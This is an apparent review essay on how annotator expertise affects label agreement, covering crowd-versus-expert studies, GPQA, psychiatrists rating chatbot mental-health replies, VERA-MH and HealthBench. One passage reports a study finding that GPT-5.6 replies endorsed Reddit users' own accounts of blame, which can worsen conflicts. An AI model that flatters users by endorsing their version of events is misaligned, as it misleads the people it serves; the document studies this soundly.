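*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known case for doing without specialists. It collected ten labels per item on five language tasks from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines that six experts had already rated for emotions such as anger and joy, and for how positive or negative they were. A single expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other experts' ratings at about 0.58, compared with 0.43 for a single worker's, but the average of four workers' ratings did as well as one expert's.

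This figure of four varies by emotion. Two workers were enough to match one expert on anger, surprise took nine, and ten workers still fell slightly short on fear. In another task, workers chose the right meaning of "president" in 177 passages. Their majority vote differed from the reference label in only one passage, where the reference label turned out to be wrong. The whole collection of 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

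Pooling labels works when annotators make their mistakes independently. If each worker is right on 70% of items and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote of five is right on 84% of items, and a vote of fifteen on 95%. But if an item misleads most lay readers, so that each has only a 40% chance of labelling it correctly, a vote of fifteen gives the right label only 21% of the time, and adding workers makes the result worse. Whether a crowd can replace specialists therefore depends on whether its members share a gap in their knowledge.

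Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they thought non-experts could do naturally or learn easily, so their result doesn't extend to tasks that need outside knowledge. It also doesn't hold for every task about ordinary language. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared the median crowd rating of each summary with experts' ratings on coherence, consistency, relevance and fluency. On consistency, the crowd's alpha against the experts was −0.35, worse than chance, while an automatic judge reached 0.65. Alpha counts differences in leniency as disagreement, which may explain part of the gap. But the crowd also failed to separate the four criteria, which suggests that workers rated their general impression instead of applying the definitions.

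### Medical and scientific text

Labelling a medical sentence can require less medical knowledge than one might expect. In *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing*, Li, Good and Su (2015) asked crowd workers whether sentences from medical abstracts claimed a link between a drug and a disease. Ten workers labelled each of 60 sentences, and their pooled label matched the published expert label on 43.

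The crowd matched the experts on all 20 sentences where the three original expert labellers had agreed, and all 17 mismatches came from the other 40. One of these sentences reported that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, had been "suggested" to contribute to birth defects such as clefts. The experts labelled it as claiming no link, the crowd labelled it "speculative", and Li and colleagues think the crowd was closer to the truth. The crowd had been screened, though, and only 32 of the 168 people who took the entrance quiz passed it.

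Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, ran a larger test of the same kind, with 975 medical sentences, 15 workers per sentence, and one medical student per sentence as the expert. They scored each source of labels by F1:

| Source of labels | F1 |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen worker | 0.35 |
| Majority vote of workers | 0.85 |
| Medical student | 0.90 |
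| Workers pooled by how clearly their votes favour a label | 0.91 |

The last two figures do not differ significantly, and they depend on choices that favour the crowd. When crowd and student disagreed, one of the paper's authors decided which was right, and Dumitrache and colleagues chose the cut-off for the pooled votes that gave the highest F1 on the same data. A cautious reading is that many workers together come close to one medical student on this task, but the study did not compare them with practising physicians.

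Identifying a sentence's role in an abstract seems to need even less biomedical training. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, used the CODA-19 labelling scheme, which sorts pieces of abstracts into background, purpose, method, finding and other. A pathologist who had helped design the scheme and a doctoral student in informatics both labelled 3,177 pieces from 200 biomedical abstracts, with a kappa of 0.788. The student's labels matched the pathologist's on 85.9% of pieces.

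The 415 crowd workers had the same instructions, but the majority vote of 20 workers was right on fewer than half of the pieces, and most individual workers were right on only 20% to 30%. He et al. then removed workers who seemed careless and weighted the rest by their estimated reliability, which raised the best pooled result to 81.5%. The student also had no biomedical training, so the student's lead over the unfiltered crowd probably reflects care and familiarity with the labeling scheme. The comparison includes only one specialist and one outsider, both of whom co-wrote the paper.

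Checking whether a medical claim is true should be a better test of training, because the annotator has to find and interpret evidence. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable*, Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues (2024) gave ten claims from tweets to a lay crowd of nine master's students in computational linguistics and an expert crowd of ten people with a background in medicine or biomedicine. Each person searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and labelled the claims as supported, partially supported, partially refuted, refuted or unverifiable. The researchers also compared both crowds with their two in-house annotators, who had labelled the full dataset of 1,448 claims and had experience with biomedical tweets but no formal medical training.

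| Comparison of verdicts | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Lay crowd, with one another | 0.24 |
| Expert crowd, with one another | 0.22 |
| In-house labels and lay majority | 0.30 |
| In-house labels and expert majority | 0.40 |
| Lay majority and expert majority | 0.65 |

Wührl and colleagues conclude that expertise had no substantial effect on reliability. With only ten claims, the study could not have detected a moderate effect, and the 0.02 gap between the groups is not evidence for or against one. The conditions also differed, since the students worked together on site and the biomedical group worked online and anonymously.

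Even with low agreement in both groups, one could be more accurate than the other. The majority verdicts of the two crowds matched on eight of the ten claims. On the other two, the expert crowd found supporting evidence and the lay crowd found none. When two experts both judged a claim to be supported, they had cited at least one paper in common in 33% of cases, compared with 48% for the lay crowd. Wührl and colleagues interpret this as experts choosing evidence more selectively. If that is right, training changed how people searched and sometimes helped them find more, but slightly lowered their agreement. The in-house labels can't show which crowd was more accurate, because the people who produced them had no medical training.

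### Judging whether a reply helps

Specialists and crowd workers differ more clearly when they judge how well a reply supports someone in distress. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another responds. Three communication experts rated them on 21 questions, such as how much the reply dismissed the other person's emotions. Crowd workers and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the same conversations.

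The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowd's average rating, and 0.60 between the experts' median and the model. (Kumar and colleagues give the crowd figure as 0.20 in their discussion, but their results for the separate questions support 0.33.) The median of three experts is steadier than any single expert's rating and so easier to agree with. These figures therefore somewhat overstate the model's agreement relative to the experts' agreement with each other, and probably understate the crowd's gap. Two of the three experts had also worked together as teacher and trainee, which may have brought their ratings closer.

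The crowd's ratings were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations where the experts' median rating marked the reply as dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Experts took the reply "we all wish things were different" as brushing the problem aside, while different workers saw validation, encouragement and understanding in it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters give credit for good intentions, whereas the experts rated what the reply said. Neither pooling the workers' ratings nor giving some workers an hour's training closed the gap, as one would expect if the workers shared this habit.

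The experts' labels are not necessarily the right ones here. The people who had shared their problems also rated the replies on nine of the questions. On six of these, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that politeness may have inflated both the crowd's ratings and the support-seekers' own. Even so, a benchmark of whether people feel understood would need different annotators from a benchmark of whether replies follow communication theory.

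Clinical training seems to help annotators notice effects of a reply that its recipient can easily miss. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) examined GPT-5.6's replies to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Annotators labelled, among other features, whether a reply endorsed the user's own account of what happened and who was to blame, which can make a conflict worse. The majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained annotators had identified, though it correctly cleared 86% of replies without one. Lay raters also found replies written in the role of a friend about as helpful as those written in the role of a therapist, even though the friend's replies endorsed more. Since even the majority vote missed 40% of endorsements, the result suggests that lay raters tend to overlook the same ones, so adding more lay raters would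 probably not help.

*Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), a smaller study of medical answers, points the same way. Five physicians, mostly still in specialty training, rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. Their ratings differed clearly between the systems on accuracy, completeness and potential harm. Ten laypeople rated all three systems favourably and similarly, but they judged qualities such as trust and ease of understanding, so the two groups were not labelling the same thing. For ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more complete and accurate.

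### Lawyers and contracts

Several studies comparing lawyers with different amounts of experience suggest that more legal training does not always bring annotators closer together. In *Conceptual Questions in Developing Expert-Annotated Data*, Ma, Waldon and Nyarko (2023) describe a small pilot in which annotators judged the overall coherence of contracts that were each drafted for a particular deal. Even the most highly trained experts differed considerably, so advanced legal training was not enough to produce a shared label when annotators judged a whole document against an open-ended standard. The pilot had no lay group, so it can't show whether laypeople would differ more. Ma and colleagues argue that such projects need to rethink the usual way of collecting labels.

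Experience seems to matter less when the task is to find specific material. In a study published by the contract-software company Zuva, nine lawyers reviewed 50 contracts for five topics, as they would before a company is sold. They mostly agreed on where the relevant text was, but less on how much of it to mark. Lawyers with more experience of this kind of review did not differ strongly from those with less.

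*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) measured agreement within three groups who identified issues in contracts. Agreement was 0.72 among senior lawyers, 0.77 among junior lawyers and 1.00 among reviewers at outsourcing firms. These figures are Cronbach's alpha, not Krippendorff's alpha. Cronbach's alpha equals the ICC(3) for the average of several annotators, so it tends to rise as annotators are added. This helps to explain why all the participants together scored 0.92, well above either group of lawyers. The difference between senior and junior lawyers is small and could be noise. If the pattern is real, the most likely explanation is that outsourced reviewers keep closely to their instructions and use the least independent judgement, while senior lawyers have their own views of which issues matter.

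### Using the gap as a test of the questions

David Rein and colleagues built GPQA, a 2023 set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and checked the questions by comparing how specialists and outsiders answered them. A specialist wrote each question, and other specialists in the same field then tried to answer it. So did skilled outsiders, who held or were working towards doctorates in other fields. The outsiders could search the web freely but could not use AI assistants, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average.

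On GPQA, specialists chose the reference answer 65% of the time and outsiders 34%, where guessing would give 25%. Corrected for guessing with the formula for chance-corrected agreement, those figures become 0.53 and 0.12. The main weakness of comparisons with anonymous crowds is that poor results may come from carelessness. GPQA's outsiders were able and motivated, so their low score most plausibly reflects a lack of training in the field. Ambiguous questions are a less plausible explanation because they would have hurt both groups.

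GPQA's design provides weaker evidence that its answers are correct. The specialists missed about a third of the questions, and they scored only 74% even after discounting mistakes they later recognised. The most widely used subset, GPQA Diamond, contains 198 questions that, roughly, the specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, so the gap on those questions is partly due to how they were selected. The scores of 65% for specialists and 34% for outsiders come from a broader set and are better evidence that expertise matters.

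Models have since outscored both specialists and outsiders. The best GPT-4 system scored 39% when GPQA appeared, and Google reported 91.9% on GPQA's Diamond subset for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The gap between specialists and outsiders therefore no longer indicates which questions are hard for a leading model. An outsider using such a model would score far above the original 34%, so anyone repeating the test has to enforce the ban on AI help.

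### Which tasks need the training?

Expertise changes the label when the right answer depends on knowledge or standards that the text does not supply. In the chest-pain example, any careful reader can tell whether the chatbot mentions an emergency department, but deciding whether "go if it gets worse" is safe advice requires knowing how heart attacks develop. Both criteria could appear in the same rubric, so builders could give the first to trained lay annotators and reserve physicians for the second, though few datasets separate their criteria this way.

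For tasks that mainly involve reading and sorting, expertise may change only the spread of the labels, and it can change it in either direction. James considers legal experts often essential because they apply specialised concepts consistently. That fits tasks with settled definitions, such as finding a liability cap. It fits less well with judging a contract's coherence, where each lawyer has to decide what coherence requires. (Differences within a single profession raise further questions, which the next section takes up.)

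A clear guideline can replace much of the expertise if it breaks the judgement into observable steps. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used yes-or-no labelling tasks and 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts independently, as did 165 crowd workers and 13 language models. All but the weakest model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with them less often. All the groups tended to disagree about the same texts. The researchers take this as a sign that the disagreement came from ambiguity in the texts or guidelines rather than from one kind of annotator's errors. Consistent with this, rewriting a vague guideline raised agreement among the students and between students and models.

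The investment-advice benchmark ShiJianBench is a similar case from finance. Two newcomers who had only the written guideline agreed with each other at least as well as the original annotators had. Selecting workers carefully can also make up for some missing training. For *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (2018), researchers had at least three lay workers label each of 5,000 medical abstracts. They began with the least technical labels and gave the harder ones only to workers who had done well.

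Writing the guideline can still take considerable expertise. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), four senior law students sorted paragraphs from court opinions by whether the judge interpreted a statute in a "formal" way, in a "grand" way, or not at all. They tested and revised their definitions every week for a semester, and it took them weeks to label consistently. Agreement rose after the project introduced a chart that broke each decision into simpler questions. Someone without legal training might be able to follow that chart, but the law students developed the definitions behind it.

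## Why do specialists in the same field disagree about the same answer?

Clinicians can disagree about a diagnosis even when they can question the patient. When psychiatrists tested the fifth edition of their diagnostic manual, two clinicians assessed each patient separately, and Borgohain and Mariathas cite a kappa of only 0.28 for their agreement on major depression. An annotator who grades a chatbot's reply has only the text, so some disagreement within a profession is unsurprising.

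The amount of disagreement varies widely between studies, though. In two 2026 studies of chatbots' replies to people in mental distress, three psychiatrists reached an alpha of 0.15 in one and six clinicians reached 0.77 in the other. HealthBench's physicians fall in between, at about 0.36. These differences are hard to interpret without separating two ways annotators can disagree.

### Leniency and annotator-by-item disagreement

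One annotator may rate everything a little higher than another, which is a leniency difference, or the gap between them may change from item to item, which is annotator-by-item disagreement. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call these level noise and pattern noise, respectively, in their 2021 book *Noise*. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) summarise the book's categories in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* and look for them in 14 studies of physicians.

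Pattern noise has two parts. Stable pattern noise is a person's lasting reaction to a certain kind of case. Dlugos and colleagues give the example of a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer, and who now sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries). Occasion noise comes from passing circumstances, as when the same doctor is running late and attributes the next patient's chest pain to a strained muscle. One study in their review asked surgeons about the same 19 test cases twice. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers reversed.

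Annotators can be equally lenient overall and still disagree often. For example, an emergency physician and a general practitioner labeling the same 100 items might each be stricter about the problems they know best.

| Items | Emergency physician: met | General practitioner: met |
|---|---|---|
| 50 on urgent symptoms | 30 | 45 |
| 50 on long-term conditions | 45 | 30 |
| All 100 | 75 | 75 |

Both physicians mark 75% of the items "met", so comparing their averages shows no difference. But they must disagree on at least 15 items in each row, or 30 in all, so Scott's pi is at most 0.20.

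Researchers can separate lasting differences of view from passing lapses if each rater rates the same answer more than once. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), a benchmark paper, divides the total variance in ratings into four parts: differences between the answers, differences in raters' leniency, the interaction between rater and answer, and error. Error measures how far a rating departs from the same rater's average for the same answer. If each rater rates each answer only once, error is zero by construction, and any passing lapses are counted in the interaction. Most expert benchmarks collect one rating per rater per answer, so the interaction in their data combines lapses with lasting differences of view.

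*Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a model from educational testing that estimates each rater's overall severity, plus a separate term for each pair of rater and rubric item. In its data on hate speech, language models seemed to apply the severe rubric items more literally than people did, but the overall "hate speech" label more broadly. A single severity score per rater would average these two tendencies.

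The word "noise" also implies that disagreement is a fault, because the book defines it as unwanted variability among people who ought to be interchangeable. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview about the book, Sibony says that when two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, but it is less clear that someone must be wrong when experts disagree about how firmly a chatbot should urge a distressed person to see a professional. The psychiatrists in the next study disagreed most about a question of that kind.

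### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate chatbots' answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The messages covered risks such as suicide, self-harm, delusions, eating disorders and substance use, at three levels of severity and three levels of directness. Four language models each answered 90 messages, giving 360 answers. The psychiatrists did not know which model had written each answer.

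The annotators rated every answer on eight factors, each with a 5-point scale and a written description of every point. They first spent 90 minutes in a calibration session, going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. They then worked independently and produced 8,640 ratings. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes.

| Factor | ICC for one annotator | Alpha | Mean, psychiatrist A | Mean, psychiatrist B | Mean, psychiatrist C |
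|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
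| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.147 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

The ICC is the absolute-agreement form for a single annotator, and every value is in Cicchetti's "poor" band. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the values to between 0.22 and 0.56, still "fair" at best.

The lowest figures are for boundaries, the factor that covers whether the chatbot makes its limits clear and recommends professional help. Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 as structured disagreement, in which some raters scored an answer low when another scored it high. The psychiatrists' average scores did differ in this way, but the negative alpha doesn't mean that they ranked the answers in opposite orders. If two annotators give every answer a 4 and a third gives every answer a 2, alpha is −0.50 even though none of them has ranked any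 answer above another.

Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a score of 2 for boundaries, while psychiatrist A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. A rough calculation from the published means and counts suggests that differences between the psychiatrists' average scores account for more than half of the variance on this factor. Jafari and colleagues also point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A scored 4, but this adds little because C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers.

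Jafari and colleagues describe C as the strictest rater overall, one who thought the answers both more harmful and less helpful than the other raters did. This depends on whether higher scores on the two harm scales mean more harm or less, and the paper is inconsistent about that. In the discussion of results, a higher harm score means more potential harm. The rubric in the appendix is the reverse, with a severity score of 1 meaning that death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 meaning no foreseeable harm. The methods section matches the appendix, since it defines 5 as the best score on every factor.

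The appendix is almost certainly right that higher scores mean less harm. If they meant more harm, C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 would mean that C thought most of the answers were likely to kill someone. On the appendix's reading, C found the answers less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did, but still thought they handled boundaries badly and showed little empathy. Those views are consistent with each other, but the paper attributes a different position to C. On this reading, psychiatrist B, who was the most concerned with keeping people engaged, also saw the most potential harm.

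Disagreement was somewhat greater on dangerous topics. Ratings differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and hallucinations, and 0.46 points for answers about ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is only 0.14 points on a 5-point scale. Comparing a topic near the top of the ten, ranked by disagreement, with the one at the bottom also tends to exaggerate the gap.

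### Do the psychiatrists' outlooks explain their ratings?

In the interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly generous to those that could not. Psychiatrist B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold answer may lead a person to close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Since a chatbot cannot know these, C gave a high score for boundaries only when the chatbot said that it was an AI and not a professional. For the same score, A required only that the answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

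Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from these outlooks, all defensible in psychiatric practice, and not from measurement error. The interviews make this plausible, but the study can't establish it with only one psychiatrist per outlook. Something else particular to C, such as a habit of using the low end of a scale or a personal view of what AI should be allowed to do, could produce the same data.

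The psychiatrists also differed in experience and specialty. A had four years of clinical experience, B had 13 and C had eight. A specialised in children and adolescents, B in adults, and C in both. Their scores don't closely follow their training either. A and C share a specialty and two forms of therapy that B does not list, yet their scores on boundaries are the furthest apart.

The researchers interviewed the psychiatrists after the ratings and analysed the interviews specifically to explain the patterns they had found. People can usually give a sensible reason for a score they have already given, whether or not that reason produced it. C said explicit disclaimers were needed because a chatbot has no information about the user's situation, but a psychiatrist mainly concerned with safety could easily hold the same standard. To test whether outlook affects the ratings, researchers would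 need several psychiatrists with each outlook, all of whom declared it before rating. If it does, those who share an outlook should agree with each other more than with the rest.

Some of the disagreement about boundaries may also come from the rubric. Level 2, "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", combines two faults, so an answer that has no disclaimer but does not overstep has no obvious place on the scale. Level 4 requires both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. C seems to have emphasized the statement, and A the recommendation.

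Jafari and colleagues argue that the gap came from a difference of values and not from confusion about the rubric, but both could be true. If the rubric had separate items for disclosing that the answer comes from an AI and for recommending professional help, A and C might have given the same label on each item. They would still have disagreed about how much each item matters.

They also doubt that more calibration or more experts would help. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article from the university institute that partly funded the work, describes an informal poll of more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting. The psychiatrists split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. This suggests the disagreement was not limited to three people, though the article doesn't report whether a psychiatrist's outlook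 predicted their vote.

Adding more experts would make the average rating more stable. If the additional psychiatrists resembled these three, the average of ten would be fairly stable, with a pooled ICC of about 0.79. But it would still be a compromise between standards that some of the ten reject.

### Six clinicians from one company

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, report much higher agreement on a closely related task. They tested VERA-MH, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. The benchmark comes from Spring Health, a mental health company that also employed all six annotators. Two were psychologists, and four were counsellors or family therapists who led teams. The six had 8 to 21 years of clinical experience.

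The clinicians read 90 simulated conversations of at most 20 turns or 4,000 words, in which one language model played a person in distress and another was the chatbot. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot they were reading. They filled in a form of 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts when there was a sign of risk, rather than rating its behaviour on general scales.

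The answers on the form decided the rating for each of five dimensions: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, holding a supportive conversation, and respecting the limits of AI. The four possible ratings were "best practice", a middle rating for behaviour that was flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone, "high potential for harm", and a separate rating for conversations with no sign of risk. The worst item decided each dimension's rating, so one serious failing was enough for "high potential for harm".

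Alpha across all dimensions was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.82 from resampling whole conversations. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases (75%).

The most common disagreement, found in 63 of the 229 disagreeing pairs of ratings, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This is partly due to the scoring rule, because two clinicians who differ on a single item can end up at opposite ends of the scale. Clinicians disagreed most about guidance to human care.

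In 113 cases two clinicians outvoted the third. If professional training mattered much here, the two counsellors or therapists should often have outvoted the psychologist. By chance alone this would happen in about 38 of the 113 cases, but it happened in only seven. In the other 106, the two counsellors or therapists disagreed with each other and the psychologist sided with one of them, so the splits did not follow the line between professions. The psychologists may have been outvoted so rarely because they applied the form more consistently, so that most lapses came from the other two raters.

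Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that their six panelists were coworkers, whose shared procedures, culture and rules on risk may have raised agreement. They do not know whether clinicians without such intensive training would agree as well. One of the six had also helped write the profiles of the simulated users.

### Why the two results have no single explanation

The studies differ in too many ways to show that either the form or the shared employer caused the difference in their results.

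| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Three psychiatrists, chosen for their different specialties and orientations | Six clinicians from the company that built the benchmark |
| Material | Single answers to one message | Conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Topics | Ten or more kinds of mental health risk | Suicide risk only |
| Task | Eight 5-point scales | 30 specific items that determine four possible ratings |
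| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Pooled alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 |

Agreement statistics also fall when the rated items are alike. In the psychiatrists' study, most average scores were between 3.5 and 4.5, so the same psychiatrists might have had higher agreement scores on a set that contained more bad answers. Spring Health's clinicians, by contrast, wrote the simulated users to cover everything from no risk to immediate risk, and the ratings were spread fairly evenly over the categories.

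Feedback between rounds is the easiest of these differences to assess. Alpha was 0.81 for the first 30 conversations, 0.78 for the first 60 and 0.77 for all 90. Agreement was high before the clinicians received any feedback, so the feedback can't have created it, though it may have kept their judgments from diverging. The training before the first round may have produced the high agreement. However, each set of 30 used a different chatbot, and the clinicians agreed most about GPT-4o, so the order of the sets could hide a small effect of the feedback.

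The form probably did contribute to the agreement. The psychiatrists split over whether an answer must say that it comes from an AI, and the VERA-MH rubric decides that point in advance. A chatbot that never tells or reminds the user that it is an AI gets the middle rating, which is for flaws that are unlikely to hurt anyone. A clinician in C's position would have had to follow this rule or openly break it. Some of the agreement therefore shows that the clinicians could apply the rule, but not that they would have chosen it themselves.

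A better experiment would have both panels grade the same answers, each using the 5-point scales for a random half and the 30-item form for the rest. Half of the annotators in each panel would start with the form, since practice with one rubric may affect how they use the other. All annotators would receive the same preparation and feedback.

If both panels agreed well when using the form and poorly when using the scales, the rubric would be the likely cause. If the colleagues agreed well using either one and the psychiatrists agreed poorly using either one, the likely cause would be the choice of panel. The result would be mixed if, for example, the form helped the psychiatrists much more than it helped the colleagues. Using colleagues from several companies would show whether one employer's habits were responsible.

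### HealthBench: 186 physicians and 60,896 labels

Both mental health panels were very small. HealthBench is the best source for a larger group, because OpenAI, which built it, collected physicians' labels to check the benchmark's automatic grader. OpenAI listed many possible reasons why physicians disagreed, including ambiguous criteria, clinical specialty, risk tolerance and communication style. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much each kind of reason contributes to the disagreement.

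In the dataset, 186 physicians gave 60,896 labels of "met" or "not met" to 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of 34 criteria. Of these labels, 77.0% are "met". The physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model that divides the variance in the labels among the physician, the criterion and everything else. Differences in leniency between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance. The criterion explained 15.8%, because physicians mark some criteria "met" much more often than others. The remaining 81.8% was residual.

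The low figure for leniency seems reliable, because removing the labels of seven physicians with unusual pass rates lowered the share of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points. A careless or unusually harsh minority therefore can't explain why physicians disagree on more than a fifth of cases.

The researchers also found no effect of specialty, but this result is weak. The dataset doesn't give physicians' specialties, so the researchers used a language model to sort the questions into 26 fields and inferred each physician's specialty from the questions they had graded. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases fell in the inferred specialty, so many of the inferences are probably wrong. The researchers then checked whether splits were more common when a physician graded outside that specialty. A more direct test of background would be to check whether two physicians from different specialties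 split more often than two from the same one.

Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had already judged, for 8,526 of the cases, whether the patient's question contained uncertainty and, if so, what kind.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Share split | Odds of a split, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
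| Some that more information would remove | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Physicians can agree that the evidence does not settle a medical question, and then agree on whether an answer makes that clear. They may disagree more when a patient leaves out information, such as their age or medical history, because each physician has to guess it.

However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variance in whether a case is split. The comparison also doesn't appear to control for which criterion was being graded. Questions with missing information may more often come with criteria about asking for the right details, which are harder to grade. HealthBench's criteria on seeking context had the highest share of splits, at 30.0%, compared with 19.2% for its criteria on expressing uncertainty.

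### How much of the residual is disagreement?

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, which would make it almost entirely disagreement between physicians. This overstates the disagreement, because their model has no term for the case. Even if every physician agreed on every label, some answers would meet a given criterion and others would not. Neither the physician nor the criterion could account for that difference, so it would end up in the residual.

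The published figures allow a rough estimate of the two parts. (The estimate is not in Borgohain and Mariathas's paper.) With 77.0% of labels "met", two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time. Two physicians who labelled the same case differed about 22.5% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement by Scott's method is therefore

1 − 0.225 / 0.354 = 0.36

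About 64% of the total variance is between physicians who labelled the same case, and about 36% is from differences between cases that physicians agree on. Leniency accounts for 2.4 points of the 64%, leaving about 61% as disagreement beyond leniency. The criterion accounts for 15.8 points of the 36%, leaving about 21% for real differences between answers judged by the same criterion.

| Source of variance in the labels | Borgohain and Mariathas's model | Rough estimate |
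|---|---|---|
| Physicians' leniency | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Real differences between answers | Part of the 81.8% residual | About 21% |
| Disagreement beyond leniency | Part of the 81.8% residual | About 61% |

About 6% of the cases had more than two physicians, and larger groups are more likely to disagree, so the true disagreement rate for pairs is slightly below 22.5%. Using 22.0%, the average for pairs in Borgohain and Mariathas's model, changes the agreement to 0.38 and the 61% to about 60%.

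The same confusion affects Borgohain and Mariathas's comparison of their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians on another medical benchmark, MedHELM. They suggest that the "met" or "not met" format may have hidden some structure in HealthBench's labels. But the 2.4% measures how much physicians differ in leniency, while the 0.43 measures how far clinicians agree. The corresponding ICC for HealthBench is about 0.36, which is not very different from MedHELM's.

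With this estimate, the three studies can go side by side. The share of matching labels is the average over pairs of annotators.

| Study | Possible labels | Matching labels | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three psychiatrists | 5 | 34% | 0.15 |
| HealthBench | 2 | 78% | 0.36 |
| VERA-MH | 4 | 83% | 0.77 |

HealthBench's physicians gave matching labels almost as often as VERA-MH's clinicians did, but HealthBench's agreement score is 0.36 and VERA-MH's is 0.77, mainly because the scores correct for chance agreement. Chance agreement is 65% for HealthBench, which has two labels, one of them common, and 28% for VERA-MH, whose clinicians used four labels fairly evenly. The 0.77 also pools five dimensions with very different typical ratings, so the clinicians got some credit for agreeing that chatbots usually do well on one dimension and badly on another. The psychiatrists matched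 on only a third of ratings, so their low agreement isn't a result of correcting for chance.

### Where background could act

In HealthBench, the physician's identity explains only 2.4% of the variance. That figure covers only overall leniency, so it doesn't show that annotators' backgrounds are unimportant. If background makes a physician strict about some cases and lenient about others, as in the example of the emergency physician and the general practitioner, its effect falls within the 61%.

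Comparing raters' average leniency can miss large disagreements on individual factors. Two of the three psychiatrists, B and C, averaged 3.76 and 3.64 over all eight factors, but C scored 1.4 points lower than B on boundaries and 0.8 points higher on both harm factors. Across all their ratings, B gave the higher score 37% of the time and C 31%.

HealthBench shows a hint of the same pattern. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried a model in which each physician could be strict or lenient on each criterion separately. The new term accounted for half of the 15.8% of variance that they had attributed to the criterion. Taken at face value, nearly 8% of the variance comes from particular physicians reading particular criteria in their own way, about three times as much as comes from overall leniency. They report this result in a single sentence without an interval, so it deserves some caution.

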